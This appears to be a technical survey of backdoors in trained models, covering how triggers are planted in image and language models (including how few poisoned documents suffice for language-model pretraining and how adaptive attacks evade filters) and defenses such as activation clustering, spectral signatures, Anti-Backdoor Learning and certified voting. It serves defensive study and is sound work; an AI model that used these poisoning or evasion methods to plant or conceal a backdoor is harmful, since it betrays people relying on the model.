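# Detecting and Removing Backdoors in Trained Models

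## What is a backdoor, and what can a defender see and change?

A backdoor (or trojan) is a hidden behavior in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or condition that an attacker chose in advance. When the trigger is present, the model produces the attacker's target behavior, such as reading a stop sign as a speed-limit sign or writing insecure code. On other inputs, the model works as its owner expects.

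Backdoors are a practical worry because few people who use a model oversaw every step of how it was made. A neural network's behavior depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can yet read a behavior from those numbers as a programmer reads source code. Because training is expensive, many organizations pay an outside firm to do it, or download a finished model and adapt it. Those that train their own often rely on data from the public web. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed what a dishonest trainer could do with an image classifier, and many papers on attacks and defenses followed. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of TrojAI, a multi-year program on the problem that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2019.

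### A model with two policies

Gu and colleagues start from what the buyer of a model can check. A user sends a network design to a trainer, who returns the weights. The user measures accuracy on a private validation set and accepts the model if the figure reaches some threshold. A dishonest trainer therefore wants weights that pass this check and that also respond to a secret test P, which gives 1 if an input x has the trigger and 0 if it does not:

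- if P(x) = 0, the model answers about as an honestly trained model would;
- if P(x) = 1, the model gives the attacker's answer, which differs from the honest one.

The model is thus a conditional policy, and P can be any property that the network can learn to recognize. In a language model, P may be a phrase in the prompt or a stated year, as with the "sleeper agents" described in a later section. The validation check fails because every input in the user's validation set has P(x) = 0.

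### A worked example

CIFAR-10, the image collection that researchers use most for this work, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten equal classes. Suppose an attacker stamps a 3×3 black-and-white patch on 500 training images from the nine classes other than "airplane" and changes their labels to "airplane". *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts* (2022) and other papers use this patch as a trigger. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, is 500/50,000, or 1%. The airplane class now has 5,500 members, and about 9% of them are patched images of frogs, trucks and other non-airplanes.

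Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the average error over all the examples. In 49,500 images, the visible object predicts the label. In the other 500, the object suggests a different label and only the patch predicts "airplane", so a network that responds to the patch makes fewer errors than one that ignores it. Clean images do not have the patch, so this response adds very little error on them.

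Evaluators measure the outcome by clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). For clean accuracy, the evaluator runs the 10,000 test images unaltered; if the model labels 9,200 correctly, clean accuracy is 92%. For ASR, the evaluator sets aside the 1,000 real airplanes, stamps the patch on the remaining 9,000 images and counts how many the model labels "airplane". If it labels 8,100 that way, the ASR is 90%. (These counts are invented for the example.) The evaluator excludes the real airplanes because, if they were counted, a clean model that ignored the patch would already score about 10%. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a general ASR formula that does include them, since it averages over the entire test set.

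Published measurements at higher poisoning rates look similar. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) reports a clean accuracy of 92.35% and an ASR of 89.52% with 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned in this way and no defense. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reports 91.32% and 95.03% with 10% poisoned.

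Gu and colleagues' original experiments differed only in adding stamped copies to the training set rather than replacing the original images. On handwritten digits, their backdoored networks made at most 0.17 percentage points more errors on clean images than an honestly trained baseline, and in the attacks on a single digit, more than 99.9% of stamped images received the attacker's label. On American traffic signs, a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note caused the network to classify 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs, while average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% when the trigger was a picture of a bomb. A user might have noticed this drop by comparing the network with an honestly trained one, but users who outsource training usually have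 no such model.

The backdoor also partly survived when the network was reused. After Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored network on clean images of Swedish traffic signs, its accuracy was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it.

### How much poison does a language model need?

Poisoning one percent of a small image collection takes 500 pictures, but poisoning one percent of a large language model's training text takes more writing than most attackers could hope to produce. For some years this looked like a natural protection, because developers train larger models on more text, and a fixed percentage of more text requires more poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

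They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, with about 20 tokens, or word fragments, of text per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models in total, varying the amount of clean text and using three random seeds for each configuration. They scored the output by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. One hundred documents were not enough at any model size, but 250 were enough at all four, and increased perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

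For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents that a defender filtering the data would have to find were 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier work had assumed an attacker who controls something like 0.1%, or roughly 155,000 documents of that length for the same model.

The tested behaviors were narrow, however. One was producing gibberish, a crude target that users would soon notice. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues further trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German on a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data, but further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Only their fine-tuning experiments tested a plainly harmful behavior, complying with requests the model should refuse. The attack's success rate there hardly changed when they increased the clean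 data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, or whether a more complex behavior, such as an agent acting maliciously in particular contexts, requires more poisoned examples.

### Other ways in

To poison a model, an attacker needs access to only some of the training examples. An attacker who runs the training can also change its settings and optimize the trigger and the weights together. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 20 attacks and 32 defenses, classifies twelve of its attacks as needing only the data, seven as needing control of training, and one as belonging to both categories.

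An attacker with no access to training can implant a backdoor by editing the weights of a finished model. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, a method that implanted triggers in two language models using 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, often with an attack success rate near 100% and negligible loss of ordinary performance. The smallest edit that Abbasi and colleagues report flips a single bit in memory while the model is running. Both attacks leave the training data clean, so a defender who searches it won't find the backdoor.

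Finally, an attacker can plant a backdoor in the network's architecture, or through the software that compiles and exports it, by adding a branch to the computation that stays inactive until the trigger appears. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reports an experiment in which Langford and colleagues reset all the weights of such a network and retrained it on clean images. The architectural backdoor kept an attack success rate (ASR) of 96.2%, while the ASR of a BadNets-style backdoor in the same test fell below 2%.

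Researchers disagree about how easily a reviewer would spot the extra branch. TrojAI left out architectural backdoors because, Reese and colleagues argue, a buyer can compare the network's definition with the published design. But in a user study that Childress and colleagues cite, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted branch. A compromised compiler can also add a branch after the review. The comparison is probably a good safeguard when the design is standard and the buyer inspects the file that will run.

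### What the trigger and the labels look like

The patch in the worked example is a static trigger, identical in every input, whereas input-specific triggers vary from one input to the next. In one such attack, a second network generates a different pattern for each image. Another, WaNet, slightly warps the image without adding a pattern. Both undermine defenses that search for one reusable patch. Some triggers built by TrojAI's test teams worked only on objects of one class, in one position or in one color, while others tinted the entire image like a photo filter.

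The example is also a dirty-label attack, because a person looking through the airplane folder would find frogs. In a clean-label attack, every label stays correct, so checking the labels doesn't expose the attack. The attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class, typically distorting them so that the object is harder to learn from and the network relies on the trigger.

Poisoning rates for dirty-label and clean-label attacks are not directly comparable. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) poisons 25% of the target class for its clean-label attack and 5% of all images for its other attacks. On CIFAR-10, 25% of the target class is 1,250 images, or 2.5% of the total. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tests six dirty-label and four clean-label attacks at a default rate of 10%. If that meant 10% of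 the full CIFAR-10 training set, a clean-label attacker would have to alter every image in the target class.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified, often invisibly, so that a normally trained model gets it wrong. The attacker finds the modification after training by exploiting a weakness the model already has. With a backdoor, the attacker creates the weakness and chooses the trigger, so the trigger can be an ordinary sticker.

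The difference lies in the model's history, but a defender who receives only the finished model sees only its behavior. Some adversarial patterns are universal, meaning that one pattern causes errors on many different images, much as a trigger does. Models also learn trigger-like shortcuts, called natural backdoors, from ordinary data with no attacker involved. Reese and colleagues report that such false alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI, and that a badly trained network that keeps confusing two classes can look like a backdoored one. Their test teams tried to make the models accurate and robust to adversarial examples so that the planted triggers would stand out, but a model from an unknown supplier has had no such preparation.

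### Four positions a defender can be in

A defender's options depend on the stage of this process at which they intervene. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 defenses and found that nearly 60% start from a finished model, 33% intervene during training, and fewer than 5% clean the data beforehand. The paper calls access white-box when the defender can read the weights and activations, and black-box when the defender can only send queries.

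| What the defender has | Clean data or reference models usually assumed | Defenses that are possible |
|---|---|---|
| The training data, before training | Often a small trusted subset; many methods also train a trial model on the suspect data to examine its activations | Finding and removing poisoned examples |
| The data and control of training | None for some methods; a few trusted examples per class for others | Training procedures that isolate suspect examples or limit their influence, in some cases with a proof |
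| Only the finished weights | Clean examples, commonly 5% of the size of the training set; for detectors that classify weights, a collection of clean and backdoored reference models | Trigger inversion (searching for an input pattern that produces the target behavior); inspection of weights and activations; repair by pruning, fine-tuning or unlearning |
| Only the ability to query | None, or a small clean set to calibrate an alarm | Rejecting or cleaning suspicious inputs; trigger searches that use outputs alone |

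The positions overlap, since a defender who controls training also has the final weights. TrojAI assumed the third position, in which a buyer has a finished model but cannot see how the supplier made it.

Defenses differ in how much clean data they require. In *TARE* (2026), the standard amount for five well-known methods, including fine-tuning and Neural Cleanse, is 5% clean data, or 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. The defense in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, which works during training, starts from ten trusted images per class, or 100 in all. Wu and colleagues list two methods that need only the model, the pruning method CLP and the input filter SCALE-UP. Abad and colleagues consider access to clean training data unrealistic for someone who downloads a model from a public repository, and suggest that defenses should use other data of the same kind.

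Reference models are even harder to get. TrojAI gave its teams 1,000 example models in the first image round in 2020, but only 12 in the language-model round of April 2024.

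## Can poisoned examples be found in the training data?

A defender who holds the training data can look for poisoned examples before training the final model. Few published defenses do this, although Abad and colleagues consider it more promising than repairing a model after the attack has succeeded. Reading the data by hand takes too long, so the best-known methods train a trial model on the suspect data, examine its internal representation of each example, and delete the examples whose representations look unusual. The defender then trains a new model on the rest.

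### Why poisoned examples should stand out

The network can learn to label the patched frogs in the earlier example "airplane" only if it responds to the patch strongly enough to outweigh everything in the picture that looks like a frog. It gives a real airplane the same label because of the wings and tail. Since the network relies on different features for the two kinds of image, its activations, the numbers its units produce while processing an input, should also differ. The vector of activations in a late layer is the network's representation of that input.

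The difference is much less clear in the images themselves. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) ran their outlier test directly on the pixels and found that the trigger's signal was too weak to detect. They argue that training amplifies whatever helps predict the label, and the trigger alone is a very good predictor.

### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) run every training example through the trial network and save the activations of the last hidden layer. They process the activation vectors for each labeled class separately. Because distances become uninformative when vectors have very many entries, they compress each vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which re-expresses data as a few statistically independent parts. They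 then split the class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centers.

K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues tried several tests:

- **Size.** A class with 15% poison split 15/85 in most of their experiments, while clean classes split more evenly. The margin can vanish, however: one clean class of digits split 30/70, and a class of warning signs with 30% poison split 29/71.
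- **Silhouette score.** This number is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the other one. Clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11 and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33, so the ranges overlap slightly.
- **Retraining.** The defender trains another model without the suspect cluster and lets it classify that cluster. A model that never saw the patched frogs will mostly call them frogs. The score is the number of examples that get their original label divided by the number that get the most common other label, and a score below 1 indicates poison. Poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.5.

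Retraining was the most reliable test, but it requires another training run.

When 10% of each class of handwritten digits was poisoned, the clustering sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% when Chen and colleagues clustered the raw pixels. It made no errors on traffic signs or on movie reviews whose trigger was a made-up signature. It also worked when they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, which could have led k-means to separate the digits instead of the poison. They repaired the digit model by giving the poisoned examples their true labels and continuing training. This took 14 passes over those examples, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes over the full data.

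In all these tests, poison made up between 10% and 33% of the target class, but a backdoor often needs far less. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) put 150 mislabeled images into CIFAR-10, about 3% of the target class. Activation clustering removed none of the poison from two of six well-known attacks.

### Spectral signatures

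Tran and colleagues look for a direction instead of a cluster. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and collect the representations R(xᵢ) of all examples with one label.
2. Center them by subtracting their average, R̂.
3. Find the direction v along which the centered vectors vary most, their top singular vector.
4. Give each example the outlier score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)², its squared projection on that direction.
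5. Delete the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest amount of poison the defender expects. Repeat for every label, then retrain from a random start.

They also prove when this works. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, Δ the difference between the average clean and the average poisoned representation, and σ² an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. If

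‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some cutoff on the score exists such that fewer than a share ε of the clean examples lie above it and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned examples lie below it.

This is because the gap between the groups adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along the line that joins their averages, where the variance within the groups is at most σ². When the added variance is large enough, the direction of greatest variance must point roughly along that line, so projecting the data onto that direction separates the groups.

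Suppose a class has 900 clean and 100 poisoned images and σ² = 1 in every direction. With ε = 0.1, the condition requires ‖Δ‖² ≥ 60, so the averages must be at least about 7.7 standard deviations apart. At that distance, the gap adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 60 = 5.4 to the variance, compared with a variance of 1 within each group. The overall average is a tenth of the way from the clean average to the poisoned one, so clean images have a mean score of about 1.6 and poisoned ones about 50. Deleting the 150 highest scores should then remove nearly all the poison, along with some 50 clean images. If only 1% of the class is poisoned and the distance stays the same, the gap adds just 0.6, and the top direction may reflect ordinary variety among airplanes. The proof no longer applies in this case because it requires a distance of 24.5 standard deviations.

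Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 marked images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images. The mark was a single pixel or a small X or L. Over 36 runs with their main network, filtering and retraining brought the attack success rate to within 1.5 percentage points of a clean network's rate, and accuracy on clean images stayed at about 92–93%. In the worst run, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained after filtering, which was too few to reinstall the backdoor.

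The poisoned examples that a filter misses can still be enough to implant a backdoor. In Qi and colleagues' tests of an attack with input-specific triggers, the spectral filter removed 87.8% of the 150 poisoned images, yet the retrained model still had an attack success rate of 72.4%. Clean-label poison can also evade the filter altogether. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, specifying which class to search and allowing 135 images to be flagged. The paper reports that the filter found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and about half of them for one pair.

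### SPECTRE

The numerical example assumed that clean images vary equally in all directions, but in real representations they don't. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that the class often varies little in the direction that separates the poison, in which case the top singular vector points elsewhere. When they put 125 images with a one-pixel trigger into a class of 5,000, the ASR was 62.7% without a defense and 83.4% after spectral filtering, because the filter had deleted clean images and left the poison.

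SPECTRE rescales the representations so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. This requires the covariance of the clean examples, which the defender can't compute without knowing which examples are clean. Hayase and colleagues therefore use a robust estimator, which stays close to the true value even if an adversary has corrupted a small share of the sample. The amount of data such estimators need grows roughly with the square of the number of dimensions, but the representations had 4,096 dimensions and each class had only 5,000 images. So they first project the data onto fewer dimensions, and the algorithm chooses how many for each dataset.

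The outlier score also changes. For a whitened representation h, it is

τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ − I)/(‖Σ‖ − 1)),

where Σ is the covariance of all the whitened examples, clean and poisoned, and I is the identity matrix. At α = 0, the score is proportional to the squared length of h, which counts all directions equally. As α grows, it approaches the squared projection on the single top direction. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4, so that the score can register poison spread over several directions.

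When 125 training images were poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, SPECTRE removed 124 and the attack success rate fell to zero. It found none without whitening and 51 when whitening with the ordinary covariance, so much of the gain comes from the robust covariance estimate. SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image in nine clean-label tests, including those with only 62 poisoned images, where the older spectral filter found none.

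Other researchers have had less consistent results. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on distilled datasets, which are small synthetic substitutes for much larger ones. It separated the poison well on one collection of images, but on another its accuracy never exceeded 50%, even though the testers had restricted the search to the target class. On a set of German traffic signs, Qi and colleagues found that SPECTRE removed all the poison from a BadNets attack and none from three other existing attacks. It probably searched the wrong class in those three cases, since their version deletes examples only from the class that looks most suspicious.

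### Poison without a separate cluster

All these filters depend on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean examples of the target class form distinguishable groups in the model's representations. Qi and colleagues confirmed that this assumption holds for a wide range of existing attacks, then asked whether an attacker who controls only some of the training data, but not the training process, could make it fail.

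In their attacks, some of the images with a trigger keep their correct labels, so the network has to combine the trigger with features of the object to fit the data. The triggers in the training data are also weaker and more varied than the one the attacker uses later. As a result, the poisoned representations mix with the clean ones. The table gives the share of the 150 mislabeled images that each filter removed from CIFAR-10, with the ASR after retraining in brackets. SCAn is another filter that looks for classes containing two groups. Adaptive-Blend overlays a faint picture on the whole image, and Adaptive-Patch uses small patches.

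| Filter | Six existing attacks | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | – | – (76.5%) | – (97.5%) |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% (76.0%) | 0% (97.5%) |
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13.3% (62.0%) | 10.0% (93.1%) |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% (78.2%) | 0% (97.5%) |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 6.9% (69.0%) | 0% (94.8%) |

The comparison favors the defenders because Qi and colleagues trained models with and without data augmentation (random image flips and crops) and reported whichever result was better for the defense. SPECTRE removed at least 99.8% of the poison from both of the existing input-specific attacks in this test, although Abbasi and colleagues write that classical data-cleaning tools struggle with input-specific triggers.

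Adapting the blended attack to evade detection made it less effective, with an ASR of 76.5% compared with 89.0% for the ordinary version. The adaptive attacks also became much easier to detect when the number of mislabeled images rose to 1,000. Qi and colleagues still found a difference between poisoned and clean images when they fitted a boundary with full knowledge of which were poisoned. On a different network, VGG-16, the spectral filter removed more than half the poisoned images from both attacks. Defenders can therefore still use these filters to catch careless attackers, but a clean result does little to rule out an attacker who expects them. A later section explains a proof that spectral tests fail in some cases where the backdoor is planted directly in the weights.

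### Defenses that do not need separate clusters

Qi and colleagues also tried defenses that make no assumption about clusters. STRIP blends an example with several clean images and checks whether the prediction stays the same, which would suggest that a strong trigger determines the label. When they used STRIP to clean the training data, it found all the poisoned examples from the BadNets attack, but only 21.3% of those from Adaptive-Patch and 0.7% of those from Adaptive-Blend. This is probably also because the correctly labeled trigger images weaken the link between the trigger and the label that STRIP depends on.

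Repairing the trained model worked better. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger and trains the model to ignore it, reduced the attack success rate of Adaptive-Patch to 2.2%, but the rate for Adaptive-Blend was still 72.4%. Neural Attention Distillation, which retrains the model with a fine-tuned copy as its teacher, reduced both rates to below 20%, but clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 81%. Both methods need some clean data. A defender who controls training can also try to train safely on data that still contains poison, which the next section covers.

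### Code and language-model data

Researchers have also used these filters on models that process code. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) applies activation clustering to a model's last hidden layer, because a poisoned program should activate different neurons from a clean one. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) examines the spectral method. Every attack it tested on code models had an attack success rate of 100%, even with 1% of the data poisoned. It also warns that developers comparing models might prefer the one trained on poisoned data.

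Poisoned examples are harder to find in the text used to pretrain a large language model. This text has no class labels, so a defender can't compare a suspect document with others that share its label, and training a trial model of the same size would double the cost of pretraining, the most expensive step. The share of poison can also be tiny, as with the 0.00016% of training tokens in Souly and colleagues' largest model. If we treat that figure as ε, Tran and colleagues' condition would require the poisoned average to lie more than 1,900 standard deviations from the clean one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a filter might still succeed at a smaller distance, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Fine-tuning data is easier to check. With 250 poisoned examples among 10,000, the required distance would be about 15 standard deviations, and a defender can realistically train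 on a set of that size more than once.

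## Can a clean model be trained on poisoned data, and can that be guaranteed?

A defender who controls training can use a poisoned dataset without first finding all the poison, by changing the training procedure so that the model either doesn't learn the trigger or learns it and then unlearns it. Most of these procedures are empirical. They rely on some regularity in how networks learn backdoors, and they fail against attacks that lack it. Certified defenses come with a proof that holds for every attack up to a stated size, including attacks by someone who knows the defense. So far the proofs cover only small attacks on small image datasets.

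### Anti-Backdoor Learning

A network learns a patch that always goes with the label "airplane" before it learns the varied shapes of real airplanes, because the patch is an easier clue. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* by poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks and tracking the loss (the training error on an example) separately for clean and poisoned images. The loss on poisoned images fell faster in all nine cases, and in six it was almost zero after two epochs, or passes over the data.

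The obvious response is to delete the examples with the lowest loss after a few epochs, but Li and colleagues found that this doesn't work. Some poisoned images still have a high loss at that point, and several attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 of them. After about 20 epochs, many clean images have a low loss too. Their method, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), therefore holds the two groups apart and then uses a few poisoned examples against the backdoor:

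1. For 20 epochs, the defender trains normally on any example whose loss is above 0.5. If the loss falls below 0.5, the training step is reversed to push it back up. A loss of 0.5 means that the model gives the label a probability of about 61%, so clean images hover near that level. Poisoned images drop well below it anyway, because the trigger is so easy to learn.
2. The defender sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10.
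3. For 60 epochs, the defender trains normally on the entire dataset to recover accuracy.
4. For the last 20 epochs, the defender minimizes the average loss on the other examples minus the average loss on the 500. This raises the loss on the isolated images, a procedure known as gradient ascent.

In a BadNets test on CIFAR-10, the reversal in step 1 raised the share of isolated images that were poisoned from 26% to 100%. The last step matters just as much, since 4,500 of the 5,000 poisoned images are still in the training set. When Li and colleagues deleted the 500 isolated images and retrained from scratch, the ASR stayed at 100%, but ABL reduced it to 3%. All the poisoned images depend on the same link between patch and label, so a tenth of them is enough to break it.

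Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL lowered the average ASR from 97.7% to 7.7%, with an average clean accuracy of 84.8%. Isolating the examples added less than 10% to the training time. The method did worse when the trigger blended into the image. An attack that overlays a faint pattern still succeeded 16% to 25% of the time on three datasets, and one that combines features of ordinary objects succeeded 30% of the time.

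ABL fails when the network learns the trigger no faster than it learns everything else. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might aim for this, but they left such attacks to future work. Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks, which use weak triggers and partly correct labels, would probably be a harder test than any of the ten attacks.

### Learning features without labels

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, start from the labels instead of the speed of learning. In ordinary training, the labels cause the network to group patched images together. Their decoupling-based defense (DBD) has three stages:

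1. The defender removes all the labels and trains the main body of the network by self-supervised learning. The network sees two heavily altered versions of each image, cropped or recolored for instance, and learns to give them similar representations. No label links the patch to airplanes, and the alterations often damage the patch. A patched frog therefore ends up near other frogs.
2. The defender freezes this part and trains only the final layers, now with the labels. A patched frog labeled "airplane" looks like an ordinary labeling mistake and has a high loss. The defender keeps the labels of the half of the data with the lowest loss.
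3. The defender removes the labels from the other half and fine-tunes the entire network on both halves by semi-supervised learning, which uses labeled and unlabeled data together.

ABL treats low-loss examples as suspicious, while DBD treats them as trustworthy. The methods are consistent because DBD's frozen features lack the shortcut that makes poisoned examples easy to learn.

On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned by BadNets, DBD reduced the ASR from 100% to 1.0%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.4%. The ASR stayed below 2% for every attack Huang and colleagues tried, including a clean-label one and three attacks on a subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. When they replaced the label-free first stage with ordinary supervised training and kept the rest, the ASR was again 100%. The third stage mainly restores accuracy, which was only about 82% after the second.

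DBD should fail if poisoned images cluster together even when the network learns without labels. Huang and colleagues tried to cause this by using their own self-supervised network to optimize a trigger that could alter the entire image. The trigger had an attack success rate of 99.7% against ordinary training but only 1.0% against DBD, probably because the defender's network started from different random weights. This was one attempt by DBD's own designers, so it is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

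### Planting a second backdoor

Wei, Zha and Wu (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor*, propose a defense called PDB, in which the defender controls training and plants a second backdoor. The defender stamps a secret trigger on some training examples and relabels them by a reversible rule, such as shifting each label to the next class. Once the model is in use, the defender stamps the same trigger on every input and reverses the rule on the model's output to recover the label. An input with the attacker's trigger then carries both triggers, and the defense works only if the defender's trigger overrides the attacker's.

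*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* compares all three methods with its own, called Trapping and Removing (TR). TR adds a short side branch to the network before training. The branch is too simple to learn much about animals and vehicles, but it learns triggers quickly, and the defender discards it at the end. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Trusted data | Accuracy after training on clean data | Accuracy after training on BadNets data | ASR |
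|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 91.2% | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| ABL | None | 70.4% | 86.1% | 3.0% |
| DBD | None | 70.1% | 86.9% | 1.8% |
| PDB | 10% of the training set | 82.6% | 81.6% | 0.2% |
| TR | None | 90.4% | 89.9% | 0.0% |

Accuracy after training on clean data matters because a defender usually doesn't know whether the data is poisoned. ABL and DBD always treat part of the training set as suspect. When nothing is poisoned, that part consists of good examples, and treating them as suspect lowered accuracy by about 21 percentage points in this comparison. In Li and colleagues' own test of ABL on clean CIFAR-10, the same type of network lost less than one point. It isn't clear which figure is closer to what a new user would get. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, and its ABL results for BadNets match Li and colleagues' to two decimal places, so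 they may have been copied rather than rerun.

Other attacks in the same comparison did better against DBD, and one kept an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.98% on a dataset of German traffic signs. TR had the best averages, but it depends on a delicate arrangement of extra loss terms that force the two branches to learn different things. Without those terms, the average ASR over five attacks was 91%, compared with 0.5% for the full method. A trigger with a more complex meaning could also be too hard for the side branch to learn, and the main network might then learn it instead.

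### A guarantee by majority vote

Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2021, splits the training data into disjoint parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote. It makes no assumption about what a trigger looks like or how fast a network learns it. A fixed rule must assign each example to a part based only on that example, for instance by using a hash (a number computed from the example). Training must also be repeatable, with fixed random seeds. Under these conditions, an example that the attacker inserts lands in exactly one part and can affect only one model.

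Suppose that, for some input, class a gets nₐ votes and the runner-up b gets n_b. In the worst case, each inserted example turns one vote for a into a vote for b, which reduces the lead by two. After m insertions, a still wins if

nₐ − m > n_b + m, or m < (nₐ − n_b)/2.

If 250 models cast 180 votes for "frog", 40 for "airplane" and 30 for other classes, "frog" leads by 140 votes, so 69 poisoned examples can't change the result. With 70, the vote could be tied at 110 each, and the tie-breaking rule would decide the outcome. The same argument applies when the models that cast these votes may already be poisoned. A defender can conclude that, if at most 69 poisoned examples were inserted, models trained without them would also have chosen "frog".

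The limit is lower if the attacker alters existing examples. An altered image may have a new hash and move to another part, which changes both the old part and the new one. One alteration can then affect two votes, so the guarantee covers only 34 altered examples.

More models allow a larger lead, but each model trains on less data. With 250 parts, each model trains on 200 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, very few for learning to distinguish ten kinds of object. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. The attack in the first section's example used 500 poisoned images, an average of two for each of 250 models, which is far too many for a guarantee.

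Differentially private training is another way to limit the influence of each example, by adding noise to the training steps. In Huang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it reduced clean accuracy from 94.9% to 44.2%, and the BadNets attack still had an ASR of 14.6%.

### Why the vote does not cover the trigger

The vote-counting proof compares two training sets for the same input. If the input is an image of a frog with a patch on it and the vote lead is large enough, the poisoned ensemble gives the image the same label a clean ensemble would. But the owner wants the label the frog would get without the patch, and the proof doesn't show that the two labels match.

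A guarantee against backdoors has to show that a model trained on poisoned data gives a triggered input the same label that a model trained on clean data gives the input without the trigger. Comparing the two models on the same triggered input would miss any effect the trigger has on the clean model. That effect may hardly matter for a small sticker, which a cleanly trained ensemble will usually ignore. It matters more if the trigger hides much of the object or is also an adversarial pattern that fools clean models.

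### Smoothing the training data and the input together

Randomized smoothing can provide this guarantee. The defender trains many models, each on a randomly altered copy of the training data, gives each a randomly altered copy of the input, and takes the most common answer. If the random changes are large compared with the attacker's, altered copies of the clean and poisoned data are similar, so the poisoning can't change the vote shares by much.

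RAB, which Weber and colleagues published in 2023, adds Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve) to every training image and to the input being classified. Its guarantee depends on the total size of the attacker's changes, which researchers usually measure by the ℓ2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values). If the attacker changes m training images by a distance of ε each, the total distance is ε√m. The noise therefore has to increase with √m, but too much noise makes the images unrecognizable.

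BagFlip (Zhang et al., 2022) draws a small random sample, or bag, of training examples for each model, then randomly replaces some pixel values and labels. Its guarantee covers attacks that alter a limited number of pixel values by any amount, so it suits small, bright patches.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine bagging with several kinds of noise. They show how to calculate a certificate for each combination. For Gaussian noise, suppose there are n training images, m of them poisoned, and each model trains on a bag of k. The number s of poisoned images in a bag follows a binomial distribution. The attacker may change each poisoned image, and the input, by at most ε, and the noise has standard deviation σ. Then no class's share of the vote can change by more than

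τ = Σₛ P(s) · [2Φ(r/2) − 1], with r = ε√(s + 1)/σ,

where P(s) is the probability that a bag contains s poisoned images and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 1 under the root stands for the trigger on the input. As with partition voting, the winner is safe if its lead is more than twice the possible change, or 2τ.

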